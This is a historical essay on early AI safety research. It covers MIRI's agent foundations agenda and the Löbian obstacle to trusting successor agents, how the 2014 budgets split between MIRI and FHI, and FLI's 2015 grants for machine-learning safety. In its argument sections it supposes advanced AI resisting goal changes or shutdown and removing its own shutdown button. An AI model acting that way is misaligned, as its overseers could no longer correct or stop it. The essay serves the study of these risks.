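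A powerful system told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments, because no list of instructions covers everything its makers take for granted. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted systems that learn values from examples (value learning), much as a program learns to recognise cats in pictures when nobody can write down a rule for cats. But a system that has seen many happy people labelled "good" could conclude that smiling mechanical dolls are good too. Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a method for spotting such gaps in the examples and asking people about them.

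### The Löbian obstacle

Three of the five workshops in 2013 dealt with both logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The central difficulty of Vingean reflection comes from a theorem of mathematical logic. Let T be a formal system that can express arithmetic, with fixed axioms and rules of proof. Write □P for the statement that T proves P. Because a computer can code any proof as a number, □P is itself a statement about numbers, and T can reason about it. Martin Löb proved the following in 1955:

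If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

The bracketed statement means that T can be trusted about P, in that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem shows that T, even if it is sound, can prove this statement only when it can also prove P.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Suppose that T proves (□P → P), and let S be T with the added assumption that P is false. S proves that T does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true. It follows within S that adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction, so S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, S is therefore inconsistent, which means that T together with "P is false" leads to a contradiction, and so T proves P.

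Suppose an agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but finds proofs much faster. It would like to reason as follows.

1. The successor's code allows an action only if T proves that the action is safe. The parent can prove this by reading the code.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

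The second step fails because the parent reasons within T. To use this step for a given action, it must prove in T that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do that only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would therefore have to check all the successor's possible actions in advance, which is impossible if the successor is smarter. If T included this step as an axiom for every action, T would prove that all actions are safe, including those that aren't. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also arises when an agent merely considers leaving itself switched on until tomorrow, since its future self is also a successor.

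One obvious fix is to give the parent a stronger system, consisting of T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. The parent can then approve a successor that uses plain T, but that successor can approve only one that uses a weaker system. Designers can allow for a hundred generations by starting with a system a hundred steps stronger, but each generation still uses a weaker system than the last, which is the opposite of what a self-improving machine needs.

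An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that share its essential properties, and they can do the same, like identical tiles covering a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the trust this requires as the ability to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true. Yudkowsky took a draft on the subject to the April 2013 workshop, revised it heavily based on what he learned there, and published it with Herreshoff that June. The paper stated the problem precisely and reported partial solutions. Herreshoff had found an endless descending series of systems in which each could prove the next one's conclusions true. Fallenstein's method replaced an agent's fixed place in such a series with an unspecified number, so every generation could use the same axioms.

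These constructions showed that the obstacle was not absolute, but their agents acted only on proofs, in simplified worlds. Too much trust also turned out to be a problem. If an agent has to press a button at some point and can fully trust its successor to see that this gets done, it may leave the button alone. Each successor may do the same, so that nobody ever presses it. Fallenstein found in 2014 that this failure also affects the probabilistic logic from the first workshop.

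A reader of Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested a simpler way around the problem. The parent could check only that its successor obeys the same rule and builds only successors that obey it. This is easy to prove from the code, but the reader pointed out that no later generation could then improve its logic. The proof would also show only that the successor follows the rule, not that it is safe.

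No current AI system acts on proofs, so it's fair to ask whether any of this matters for such systems. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that the difficulty might look like an artefact of formal logic. They answered that people already rely on formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that some of the same obstacles had reappeared with probabilities. Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities can escape the obstacle, but he did not show that such agents tile. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility only in 2025, in *Understanding Trust*.

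Bárász and his colleagues also used Löb's theorem to get a positive result about programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One of these programs cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When it plays a copy of itself, its definition guarantees that it cooperates if there is a proof that it does. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the two copies cooperate without communicating. A program that always betrays cannot exploit either of them.

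### The case for theory first

The agenda's wider argument has five premises.

1. A system more capable than its makers will be hard to correct. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes the goal or switches the system off, so the system will tend to resist.
2. Mistakes in its design could therefore be catastrophic and permanent. Good results in tests are not enough to exclude them, since a capable system will find strategies that never occurred to its testers.
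3. Justified confidence requires knowing exactly what problem the system is meant to solve, and why this particular design solves it.
4. Nobody can yet state the problem. There is no accepted definition of good reasoning or good decisions for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.
5. The reason why a particular design works must wait until there is a design, but people can start to define the problem now.

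So theorists should begin at once, with the definitions. To support the second premise, Soares and Fallenstein cited an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features the engineers considered relevant would never have revealed this.

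MIRI's researchers took Shannon's 1950 account of computer chess as a model for the kind of theory they wanted. Shannon described a perfect player that lists every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. No computer can complete this calculation, but it defines what a chess program should approximate. This had not always been obvious. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the moves do not follow from one another by necessity as the steps of a calculation do. MIRI treats Alan Turing's work as a similar example, since he defined computation mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

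Critics replied that ideal descriptions of intelligence had not repeated this success. Solomonoff's predictor was fifty years old in 2014, and Hutter's extension of it to an agent that also acts was fourteen. Both are about as clear as Shannon's perfect player, but neither had much helped people build real systems, an objection that Dewey later pressed. The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks because nobody had a recipe for cutting Solomonoff's predictor down to a neural network. In chess, a program that searches a few moves ahead and estimates the rest is plainly a simplified version of Shannon's player, and Shannon described such a program himself. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application had often come before theory, but claimed that safety-critical work is different because a gap between theory and application in such work can kill people.

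At the October 2013 meeting, Steinhardt and Amodei had challenged the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Steinhardt doubted that designers had to build safety in from the foundations. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it. He also questioned whether mathematicians had the right skills for the job. Amodei asked about a vision system trained by statistical learning, whose inner workings nobody understood. It might misperceive things, but he did not see why an AI that used it had to be dangerous.

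Yudkowsky did not reject machine learning altogether. He was happy to use learned components for perception, where mistakes affect only what the system believes, but nervous about those that directly govern action. He worried most about components that could rewrite the system itself, where a single error might permanently change its goals. He accepted statistical guarantees within the conditions they cover. After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel whose contents do not change, he would trust the next draw. But he thought a system that becomes superintelligent no longer meets that condition, so testing beforehand cannot show how it will behave. The underlying disagreement was over how much an AI's future behaviour resembles its past behaviour. People could in principle study that question with experiments on learning systems, as researchers on robustness already did.

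Supporters of the agenda have not always agreed on how the theory would reduce risk. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four views. The most modest is that the work clarifies some relevant topics and has some value. A stronger one is that people are too confused about agency to have any hope of aligning advanced AI, and that theory removes the confusion even if no exact theory results. The other two views require an exact theory. In the first, engineers could use it to build at least one safe system from the ground up. In the second, it would predict how any agent will behave, including one trained by people who don't understand it.

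The difference matters to the question of harm. If the aim is one safe design built from scratch, the theory helps only if the first people to build advanced AI adopt that design, and Muehlhauser himself estimated that the quickest route was a different one. A theory that covered every agent would apply to neural networks too, but it is much harder to find. Soares and Fallenstein committed to neither aim and spoke of "conceptual tools" for designing and evaluating practical methods. This is closest to the claim about confusion, which is also the hardest to test, since nobody had said how much less confused the designers would need to be.

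### What machine-learning researchers took up

Two of the six topics, value learning and corrigibility, drew interest outside MIRI. In a public question session, MIRI (2016) noted that Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley was interested in both, and that FHI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had worked together on corrigibility. That year Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau showed that people can repeatedly interrupt certain learning algorithms without teaching them to avoid or seek interruptions. This is closely related to the shutdown problem, but concerns programs that learn by trial and error.

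MIRI shares the credit with earlier researchers. In 2000, Russell and Andrew Ng had published a method for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, which Soares and Fallenstein cited as a good start on value learning. Muehlhauser had found earlier work on every open problem Yudkowsky described in 2013, including research on machines that act independently only as far as people trust them. MIRI's contribution was to ask what would happen to such methods when the machine became cleverer than its supervisors.

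Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory, and that a more intuitive list would give more weight to value learning and to constraints on what an AI may do. They kept their order because they saw more tractable questions in the design of reliable agents than anywhere else. But corrigibility and value learning were the parts that other researchers could turn into small experiments, with a learning program, a reward and a person who intervenes. Vingean reflection required an agent that reasons about a smarter one, and no such agent existed in 2014.

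## What the 2014 budgets bought, and why

In 2014, the year Soares and Fallenstein wrote MIRI's agenda, MIRI and FHI together spent about $1.75 million on AI safety. The figure comes from a tally on the AI Impacts website, which Sebastian Farquhar originally compiled for the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. How far the field leaned towards mathematics that year depends on what one counts as part of the field.

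### How Farquhar counted

Farquhar included a project if the people running it described it as AI safety work or if others in the field pointed it out to him. When an organisation worked on several subjects, he estimated the share of its spending that went to AI safety from its mix of projects. He tried to count money in the year researchers spent it, which can be long after a donor promises it. He sorted the work into types by reading websites and grant abstracts. He split the 2014 total about evenly between FHI and MIRI, or about $875,000 each.

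These are an insider's estimates. Farquhar thanked other insiders for comments or data, including Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FHI. FHI studied several threats to humanity, so its half of the total depends on how much of its work Farquhar attributed to AI. The total also depends on which organizations he counted. His 2014 total covers only FHI and MIRI, but his 2017 charts include the Center for Applied Rationality, which took over MIRI's rationality training and spent $920,000 in 2015. If the Center spent a similar amount in 2014, including it would raise the total by about half and cut MIRI's share from a half to a third.

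### What each institute did with its half

Two institutes spent nearly all the money, but they did different kinds of work. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, examined the ethics of enhancing human abilities. AI did not become a main subject until around 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012 as technical safety researchers, while their colleagues worked on ethics, forecasting and other catastrophic risks.

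Two years after Farquhar's starting date, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* still listed technical safety as only one of four core areas, along with macrostrategy, AI strategy and biotechnology safety. Most of FHI's money therefore went to work other than ideal agents or machine-learning safety.

MIRI and FHI had deliberately divided the work. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it would leave most public outreach and strategy to FHI and newer university groups, and put more effort into Friendly AI research. This made sense for both institutes, but it left technical research with little variety. MIRI did most of that research, so its preferences largely determined which way the research leaned.

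MIRI, too, spent part of its half on work other than mathematics. Its *2014 review* (2015) lists 14 technical papers and reports for the year, alongside 15 strategic analyses, five papers or chapters on strategy and 54 interviews with experts. The technical titles are mainly about self-reference, decision theory and probabilities for mathematical statements. Only one, *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, is plainly about learning. MIRI had three full-time technical researchers from April. It held only one research workshop that year so that its researchers would have time to write up results and its staff would have time to recruit.

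### The share that went to agent foundations

Agent foundations received at most 50% of the spending on dedicated work. That figure counts all of MIRI's spending, although MIRI also paid for strategy, interviews and outreach. Nobody has published a split of MIRI's budget by type of work, but if two thirds went to technical research, agent foundations received about $583,000, or a third of all spending on dedicated work.

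Agent foundations made up a much larger share of the spending on dedicated technical work. If FHI's two technical researchers cost $150,000 between them, which is only a guess, MIRI's work accounted for 80% to 85% of that spending. Some of FHI's work was also close to MIRI's subject, since Armstrong's proposal for the shutdown problem became part of MIRI's corrigibility research. Counting that work too brings the share close to 100%. The two institutes were closer by headcount, with three technical researchers at MIRI and two at FHI, if both of FHI's were still doing technical work. But the headcount doesn't include any machine-learning safety researchers either.

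Farquhar left out research on verification, control, auditing and transparency that people did for reasons other than AI safety. The cost of that research is unknown, so the table adds two hypothetical amounts for the relevant part to the technical total.

| What the total includes | All of MIRI's budget counted | Two thirds counted |
|---|---|---|
| All dedicated work | 50% | 33% |
| Dedicated technical work | 85% | 80% |
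| The same, plus $1 million of outside research | 43% | 34% |
| The same, plus $10 million of outside research | 8% | 5% |

Even on the higher count, agent foundations is less than half of the technical total if outside research exceeded $725,000. At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 a year for a researcher in industry, three researchers would have cost more than that.

According to notes published by MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser told Steinhardt in January 2014 that program analysis, which checks what software will do, and program synthesis, which generates software from a description of the task, were already receiving "way more investment" than explicit work on Friendly AI. One achievement he had in mind was seL4, a small operating-system core that Gerwin Klein and his colleagues had mathematically verified. He could imagine engineers verifying the central decision-making part of an AI in the same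 way within a few decades.

How much of this research to include in the total depends on a distinction Steinhardt drew in the same conversation. Specialists in program analysis were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but much worse at writing a requirement that captures what people want. Few tried, because the problem was known to be hard and nobody had a promising approach. Alignment research is largely about writing such requirements, so it is reasonable to count some of the outside work, but counting all of it would overstate how well the problem was covered.

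### Five explanations

The dedicated alignment field did lean toward agent foundations, at least in its technical work. Five explanations are plausible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Donors' ties | Donors who asked for mathematics, or machine-learning researchers who could not reach a donor |
| Founders' convictions | Researchers who chose theory for their own reasons and kept to it when colleagues objected |
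| Lack of proposals | AI researchers who cared about safety but had no project for anyone to fund |
| Doubts about deep learning | Leaders at MIRI who thought that learning systems would not lead to advanced AI |
| Low cost | An institute short of money that could not afford experiments |

### Donors' ties

MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014. The Thiel Foundation gave about $250,000 of this, including $100,000 to match other people's gifts. Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall gave another $200,000 in matching money, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency systems, gave about $105,000. These five donors supplied about 45% of the total. Thiel's share fell from about a third of gifts in 2010 to a fifth in 2014. Much of the rest came from people who responded to the matching campaigns and from a one-day appeal called SV Gives, which raised about $175,000.

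So a few donors still mattered a great deal, and Thiel, Tallinn and Evans had all been giving since the start of 2011 or earlier. But MIRI reported the sums without the donors' reasons, and no letter or grant condition asking for mathematics has come to light. Because MIRI had published its mathematical strategy in April 2013, anyone who gave in 2014 could have known what the money would buy. Their gifts show that they consented to the agenda, but not that they asked for it.

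McCaleb's first gift had the clearest effect. He gave about $525,000 in 2013, somewhere between 30% and 45% of that year's contributions, and Muehlhauser said it let the research programme expand sooner than he had planned. MIRI had already announced its "Friendly AI team" in December 2012, so the gift sped up the programme but didn't change its direction.

MIRI did receive some money earmarked for strategy research. At the start of 2015, it planned to keep contributing articles to AI Impacts until its earmarked funding for that work ran out. It said it was happy to support strategic research on those terms if the work took little management, but was otherwise concentrating on technical research. Donors could therefore fund work other than mathematics at MIRI, at least on a small scale. Nobody seems to have tried this with machine-learning safety, which would have needed staff that MIRI didn't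 have.

Funders' influence on what researchers did is better documented at FHI, where it came from academic funders. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong comment that blamed FHI's scattered output on a lack of unrestricted money. According to the comment, FHI had to seek academic grants and do less relevant work to get them. Outside faculty members also sat on the panels that appointed its researchers. MIRI's donors imposed nothing comparable, which left MIRI freer to follow its founder's views. If their money tilted the field, this freedom is the most likely reason.

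Personal ties had a more visible effect on recruitment. MIRI noticed that the people who had contributed most to its research had been influenced by Yudkowsky's essays, and partly for this reason it planned to publish them as a book. It also helped pay for SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers, which taught nothing about MIRI's research but brought them into contact with its social circle. People who arrived this way would tend to share MIRI's premises, and the camp selected for mathematical talent. This would have favoured theory even if donors had had no preference.

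### The founders' convictions

Yudkowsky was interested in formal goals for self-modifying machines before the major donors arrived. The conversations of 2013 and 2014 are also evidence of how his views shaped the choice of problems when colleagues disagreed.

In January 2014, Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, thought program synthesis might be even more useful than "the decision theory stuff", though he wasn't sure, and Steinhardt agreed. Muehlhauser had also drafted an article that presented safety as a matter of "trustworthy autonomous programs", which was more likely to appeal to computer scientists. But he expected it would be hard to use this framing to interest researchers in the problems that Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, considered useful. The agenda that appeared later that year followed Yudkowsky's narrower priorities. It included decision theory and left program verification to others.

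Neglectedness could explain the same outcome, since MIRI wanted problems that others ignored. The transcript of the October 2013 meeting, which Open Philanthropy published, helps separate the two explanations. Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle might turn out not to matter for AI. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he found such problems extremely difficult to extract from the larger problem. Steinhardt was more excited by the question of how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire a goal that it does not know at the start. Yudkowsky could state problems of that kind too, but not as crisply. Almost nobody was working on either question, so precision, not neglectedness, decided between them.

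Researchers disagreed about how precisely a problem had to be stated before outsiders could work on it. MIRI recorded in its summary of the meeting that Steinhardt and Dario Amodei thought a plain English description was enough, because academics are trained to formalize a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky believed that MIRI had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before it could hand the rest to anyone. If he was right, a small institute hoping to involve outsiders had to start with mathematics, because the safety problems of learning systems were too vague to hand over. But MIRI missed many possible collaborators in machine learning by waiting, if Steinhardt and Amodei were right. Nobody tested this by publishing a plain description and seeing how many people responded.

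A disagreement about shutdown shows the difference in approach. Yudkowsky asked for an agent that keeps its shutdown button when it rewrites its own code. Steinhardt suggested treating this as an ordinary software problem by constructing, for any program, a version that stops on a certain input. Yudkowsky answered that an intelligent agent would build itself a new machine without the button as soon as it could. Steinhardt accepted that this harder version mattered, but thought researchers had to solve several other problems first. He wanted to move from existing programs to more complicated ones, whereas Yudkowsky worked backwards from what a finished superintelligence would need.

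MIRI also had a historical argument for starting with theory. Its *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* gave another precedent besides Shannon's work. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds.

Yudkowsky's doubts about universities pushed the same way. He said much of his strategy came from watching the Foresight Institute try to engage academics in nanotechnology and fail. At the meeting, Karnofsky argued instead that the problem was too hard for a team Yudkowsky had trained himself, and that it needed a large, decentralised community like string theory's. He wanted MIRI to spend more time with AI researchers such as Steinhardt's colleagues. Muehlhauser replied that he already thought of much of his work as engaging academia, and that they might disagree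 only about which academics to engage. He also raised a concern about secrecy, because knowledge of how to build a safe AI could help someone else build an unsafe one.

The founders' convictions therefore explain MIRI's choices well. They can't explain why no second technical group existed to make different ones.

### Proposals and doubts about deep learning

Part of the reason is that AI researchers interested in safety had little to propose. In June 2014, MIRI reported hearing that researchers were beginning to find the problem important and to ask what they and their students could do about it. MIRI took this as demand for the agenda it was already writing. It also said it was the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research, so machine-learning researchers who wanted one had nowhere else to apply.

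There were ideas for other work. When asked in January 2014 where he would direct talented researchers, Steinhardt listed first the problem of turning people's wishes into formal requirements. He also wanted more flexible verification methods that combine logic with probability. Muehlhauser gave the example of a system that runs out of time before proving that a program is safe, but can still report 95% confidence that it is. Steinhardt also agreed that better tools for interpreting learned systems would help. He thought any system that makes predictions should have features people could use to understand it, and that researchers were already doing some work of this kind, but perhaps not enough.

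The last of these ideas is clearly machine-learning safety, and it dates from a year before the first open call. But it was a remark in a conversation, without a team or a budget, so a donor could not have funded it as it stood. Steinhardt also pointed out that researchers tend to work on what they can evaluate, and nobody had a good measure of progress on formal requirements. A donor could have paid somebody to develop one. FLI received nearly 300 applications in 2015, which suggests that proposals had been scarce partly because few people had asked for them.

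MIRI's leaders didn't express doubt about deep learning, so such doubt explains less about the 2014 budgets than one might expect. Muehlhauser's guess at the fastest route to general AI included machine learning. When Amodei supposed that Google might build a vision system as capable as the human visual cortex within 10 or 20 years, Yudkowsky discussed how to use one safely and did not question the forecast. He said he would be much more worried about existing algorithms if they ran on a computer the size of the moon. Of those present, Steinhardt was the one who questioned a method's prospects, and he did so about logic, which he thought unlikely to scale up to human-level AI.

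Many AI researchers outside the meeting did doubt that advanced AI was near. Muehlhauser described specialists who told him it was 300 years away and, when pressed, turned out never to have studied the question. People with that view had no reason to propose safety research of any kind, which helps explain why MIRI's agenda had so few rivals.

How sensible the agenda looks also depends on how soon one expects advanced AI. Steinhardt considered it very unlikely that human-level AI was ten years away. He thought timelines should influence which field a researcher chooses but hardly matter to the choice of problem within it. Muehlhauser disagreed, and later evidence supports him. By 2016, Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reached a strong consensus that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Someone in 2014 who expected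 transformative AI to be 50 years away had a much better case for starting with definitions.

### The cost of mathematics

Experiments on learning systems were not expensive, so cost alone may not explain why a small charity outside a university would choose mathematics, which needs salaries and little equipment. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards made for video games to train the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom. MIRI was also not especially cheap for the technical staff it had. Its $875,000 works out to about $290,000 for each of its three researchers, close to Farquhar's figure for industry, though that money also paid for everything else MIRI did.

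Money was not MIRI's main constraint that year. It set an ambitious fundraising goal of $1.7 million, then decided to prioritise recruitment over fundraising. Muehlhauser judged that the technical programme had still grown less than he wanted, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruitment efforts. By 2016 it held at least $2.4 million in reserve, more than a year's spending. MIRI could have afforded a machine-learning researcher if it had wanted one and found one willing to come.

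Being outside a university affected where MIRI's money came from. MIRI expected to win few grants in 2014 and had little hope of corporate sponsorship, because its work had no near-term commercial use. It therefore depended on private donors who already believed in its mission, and would have had few other sources of funding if they had disliked its agenda.

### Was anyone turned away?

The most direct evidence against the donors would be a machine-learning safety proposal that they refused before 2015, but none has come to light. The lack of one is only weak evidence in their favour, because private donors seldom publish refusals and researchers who had never heard of them would not have applied.

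Steinhardt and Amodei are the closest examples of safety-minded researchers without a funder. In 2013 both were at Stanford, Steinhardt as a graduate student in computer science and Amodei as a postdoc in biophysics. They wanted more weight on statistical methods and on AI academics. As far as anyone has reported, no donor was paying either of them to pursue safety research along those lines. But in the published conversations they asked MIRI to explain itself differently and to choose other problems, and didn't ask for money. Steinhardt offered to write up the question of how an AI could acquire an unknown goal, and Yudkowsky responded with variations on it. The 2014 agenda included value learning, a closely related subject, though Yudkowsky had been writing about it for years.

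Karnofsky opened the October meeting by saying that he often talked to Steinhardt and Amodei about MIRI's strategy and that they thought it was bad. He would later control far more money than MIRI's donors did, but in 2013 he had none to give for AI research. By 2016 he did, and both men were among the technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for him.

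## New money for machine-learning safety, 2015–2016

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and leaders of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk said that seeing so many specialists agree had moved him to give $10 million, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. He was responding to a public statement by people who built AI systems, whereas Thiel and Tallinn had come to MIRI through its own staff and writings.

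### The first open call

FLI asked for proposals that same month, with a deadline of 1 March. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), applicants first sent a summary of a few hundred words, a rough budget and a CV, and did not need prior publications on the subject. A panel then invited the most promising applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed these proposals in confidence before a panel of scientists ranked them.

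Any project was eligible if it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, not merely more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time. It expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education, but the final split would depend on the proposals it received. It also wanted to fund projects that government agencies and companies would not, and warned that projects well suited to their funding would generally be poor candidates for its grants.

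The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received about 300 applications and invited roughly the strongest quarter to continue. Its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the total requested at $105 million, 60 times what MIRI and FHI together had spent on AI safety the year before. On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards, so about one applicant in eight succeeded.

The early donors had never run such a test of what researchers would propose. But $105 million overstates how much good work was available to fund. Open Philanthropy read the first-round applications and found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's poll of its reviewers had implied. Two years later, it was also more worried about projects that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway.

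Other features of the round discouraged applicants. FLI allowed at most 15% for overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its general costs, and some applicants did not know whether they could negotiate this with their universities. FLI also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The average award was about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost.

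Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million and required FLI to spend it evenly over three years, so shorter projects would have left part of it unused. The extra money solved this problem. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After a year, six of those eight seemed to be going fairly well.

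Musk still supplied about five sixths of the money, so the round was at least as concentrated as MIRI's budget had been, yet it paid for a much wider range of research. Concentrated funding does not by itself push a field toward one kind of work. It also matters how recipients are found and whether the donor is willing to let others choose them.

### Where the money went

The table sorts the 37 awards by subject, using the summaries that FLI published and the sums it recommended in July 2015.

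| Subject | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Theories of ideal agents | 2 | $287,000 |
| Learning what people want | 4 | $640,000 |
| Reliability of learning systems | 7 | $1,105,000 |
| Verification, explanation and reasoning | 5 | $851,000 |
| Ethical rules for machines, and groups of machines | 5 | $925,000 |
| Strategy, law and economics | 10 | $2,449,000 |
| Meetings and education | 4 | $449,000 |

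These sums total about $6.7 million. FLI reported about $7 million at the time, and its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists $6.5 million.

The first five rows are technical research and total $3.8 million. Agent foundations received 8% of that, and the two rows on learning received 46%. In 2014, agent foundations had accounted for 80% or more of dedicated technical spending. Some of the sorting is debatable, but only a very odd classification would reverse the result. The table counts a project on self-modifying machines at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA under the reliability of learning systems. Counting it as agent foundations would raise that category's share to only 13%.

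That project was also a direct challenge to MIRI's approach. Bas Steunebrink, who led it, argued that attempts to prove a self-modifying machine safe rely on unrealistic assumptions and run into Löb's theorem. He proposed machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep a change only if experience supports it. In the same round, FLI also funded Ramana Kumar of Cambridge to turn the partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle, which existed only as proofs on paper, into working software.

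The awards below show how MIRI fared beside some of the researchers who worked on learning.

| Recipient | Award | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $343,000 | Inferring people's goals from what they do, allowing for the limits of their reasoning |
| Benya Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Simplified models and formal foundations for aligned agents, including corrigible ones |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,000 | Inferring preferences from people who procrastinate and make mistakes |
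| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | Acting cautiously in situations the designers did not foresee |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Systems that do what a human supervisor would have chosen |

Only three research projects received more money than Fallenstein's. The reviewers were willing to fund mathematical theory, and agent foundations' share fell because so many other people had applied.

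Russell and Evans were both working on value learning, which had been part of MIRI's 2014 agenda. Existing methods assumed that people choose the best available action, so a program that observed someone putting off a task would infer that the person didn't care about it. Evans wanted to model such lapses explicitly. Russell similarly argued that a machine should not infer from humanity's failure to cure cancer that people don't mind the disease.

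Dietterich wanted a system that would first avoid unsafe outcomes and only then pursue its goal, asking people for help when it met something unfamiliar. Percy Liang of Stanford, who received $255,000, had a related concern that most learning systems cannot detect when their assumptions have failed and keep making predictions about inputs unlike any they were built for.

Christiano proposed training a system to do what its supervisor would have chosen if asked, because having a person approve every decision is safe but becomes slow and expensive as systems improve. However, the system may predict the supervisor wrongly, and some of its tasks may be too complicated for the supervisor to judge unaided. His award was one of the smallest, but his project was arguably the closest to how companies later trained language models on people's ratings of their answers. Ngo criticises those methods for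 speeding up AI capabilities.

The 2015 round supported machine learning in general more than deep learning, the technology that later mattered most. Only two grant summaries mention deep learning by name, and those grants total $142,000. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech planned to study why object-recognition networks make confident mistakes when images are changed in ways people cannot see. Kaj Sotala wanted to find out whether deep networks could acquire moral concepts as people do.

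### The old circle's part in the shift

Tallinn was one of FLI's founders, and Dewey helped to run the competition while he was still at FHI. Five applicants worked or had worked with FHI, and MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism submitted two proposals each. Organisations already in this circle received $2.1 million, almost a third of the money. The competition's largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy and policy run jointly with Cambridge. The rest of the $2.1 million went to MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the summer camp SPARC.

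Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) identifies eight grants to people or organisations in the effective altruism community that would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without the competition. AI Impacts, then a project at MIRI, also had another source of support. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that it received $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI in the same period. The competition made more difference for the academics. Open Philanthropy judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. It thought another nine were unlikely to have happened without the competition and promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It held these views with low confidence because it had not studied the projects in depth.

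Amodei is the clearest example of an insider pushing for variety. In 2013 he told MIRI that its strategy was wrong. In 2015 he read the first-round applications for Open Philanthropy and joined FLI's review panel, where he argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to be rejected. Ten reached the second round, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff believed that none would have advanced without him. They did not name the proposals, so it's unclear whether any concerned learning systems.

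Steinhardt, the other critic at the 2013 meeting, won $88,050 for SPARC, the camp for gifted teenagers that MIRI had helped to pay for. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 grant to FLI also supported a workshop he organised in 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. By then, people who wanted more attention to machine learning were inside the network, advising its newest funder and receiving its grants. Anyone who claims that the network caused the earlier lean toward mathematics has to explain why much the same network helped to reverse it. The network may always have contained both opinions, but before 2015 only Yudkowsky's had an institute to pursue it.

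Some of the academics also had influence beyond the grants. A manager at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. The foundation consulted him and included language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals on robust AI. By early 2017, FLI reported that its grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought its money had added little to these effects, because Musk's competition would have gone ahead without it.

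### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The FLI grants paid for separate projects and gave newcomers from machine learning no shared list of problems to start on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by six researchers, provided one in June 2016. Of the six, Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. Christiano's FLI grant provided part of his support, and Amodei and Steinhardt were advising Open Philanthropy.

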